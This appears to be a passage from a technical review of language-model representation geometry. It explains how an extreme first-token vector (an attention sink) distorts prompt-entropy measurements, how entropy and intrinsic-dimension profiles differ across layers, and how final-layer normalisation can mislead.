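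However, most of the dip may come from a single token. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, examined models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. At a fixed layer in each model, usually an early one, the vector of the first token became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. This token is typically a marker for the beginning of the text. They prove that the share of the largest direction, $p_1$, must then be high:

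$$p_1 \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

Here $c$ is the squared length of the first vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others line up with the first.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens. The first vector has length 1,000, and the other 99 have length 1 and are perpendicular to it and to one another. Then $c$ is about 10,000 and $\alpha$ is 0, so one direction holds 99.99 per cent of the total. The entropy is about 0.0015. Without the first token, it would be 4.6, the highest possible value for 99 vectors. The text looks almost completely compressed even though 99 of its 100 tokens are as spread out as they can be.

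An intervention in Llama 3 8B supports this explanation. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first layer's MLP from adding anything to the first token, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. The change also removed the model's attention sinks, which are heads that direct most of their attention to the uninformative first token and so add very little. However, an earlier experiment had reduced the extreme values without reducing the sinks, so *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) measures the two separately.

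Low prompt entropy is therefore poor evidence that a model has condensed the meaning of a text, because the long vector that produces it is much the same for any text. The experiment shows that this vector causes the compression, but it doesn't show that compression makes the middle layers useful.

Studies also disagree on where the most useful layers lie. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that performance on text tasks peaked between 25 and 75 per cent of the model's depth, while the tokens were compressed. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found that similar compression begins at layer 11 of Evo, a DNA model, but recommends using layer 10, the layer before.

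### How a layer can be both spread out and compressed

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide a language model's layers into three phases. The first 20 per cent of the layers mix information between tokens, the layers from there to about 85 per cent of the depth compress it, and the remaining layers refine the model's prediction. In most of Cheng and colleagues' models, the ID peak is at about 20 to 60 per cent of the depth, which is inside the compressed phase.

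There is no contradiction, because the two measurements use different clouds of points. Suppose a layer represents three prompts of two tokens each:

| Prompt | First token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1000, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| B | (1000, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| C | (1000, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Within each prompt, the first token's long vector accounts for nearly all of the variance, so the entropy is close to 0. The last-token cloud doesn't include that vector. It contains only the last tokens of the three prompts, which form an equilateral triangle. After subtracting their average, the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible for three points.

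Skean and colleagues prove that the two kinds of entropy are linked, because strong compression within prompts limits how far apart the prompts can be. But the proof assumes that all token vectors have the same length, so minimal entropy means that every token in a prompt has the same vector, up to sign. The proof therefore doesn't cover a prompt that looks compressed because one vector is 1,000 times longer than the rest.

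Skean and colleagues compare prompts by averaging over positions, which brings the first token's long vector back into the data. If that vector has length 1,000, it contributes 20 to the average of a 50-token text but only 10 to that of a 100-token text. Differences in text length would then spread the texts out along one direction, regardless of their content. Researchers who compute mean-pooled profiles of language models should therefore leave out the first token, or at least show that including it makes no difference.

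The same cloud can even have low entropy and high ID. Viswanathan and colleagues found an ID peak among the tokens of single texts in Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B, two of the models in which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found low prompt entropy. This can happen because one extreme vector can dominate the variance of 1,024 tokens, but it supplies only one of the 1,024 distance ratios used to estimate ID and is rarely another token's near neighbour. Linear spread therefore can't explain ID profiles in general, even if it explains those of last-token clouds.

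### Why the last layer can mislead

Many language models apply an extra normalisation step after their last layer. It rescales each vector according to its size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The rescaling factor differs from text to text, so this step can change the ID. For instance, it maps the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ to the same point. The learned weights can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

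Schulte and Rügamer found that vector length jumped at the last layer in Llama and Mistral but dropped sharply in Pythia. Average cosine similarity also fell at that layer, most clearly in Pythia. If only the last point of an ID profile is measured after normalisation, a sudden change at that point may have nothing to do with how the model processes language. This is less of a problem for the protein and image profiles, because Valeriani and colleagues recorded every layer's vectors after a normalisation step.

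A rise or fall only at the last point is therefore not evidence that the model is decoding abstract information into a prediction. A change that begins several layers earlier is better evidence, because it starts before the final normalisation.
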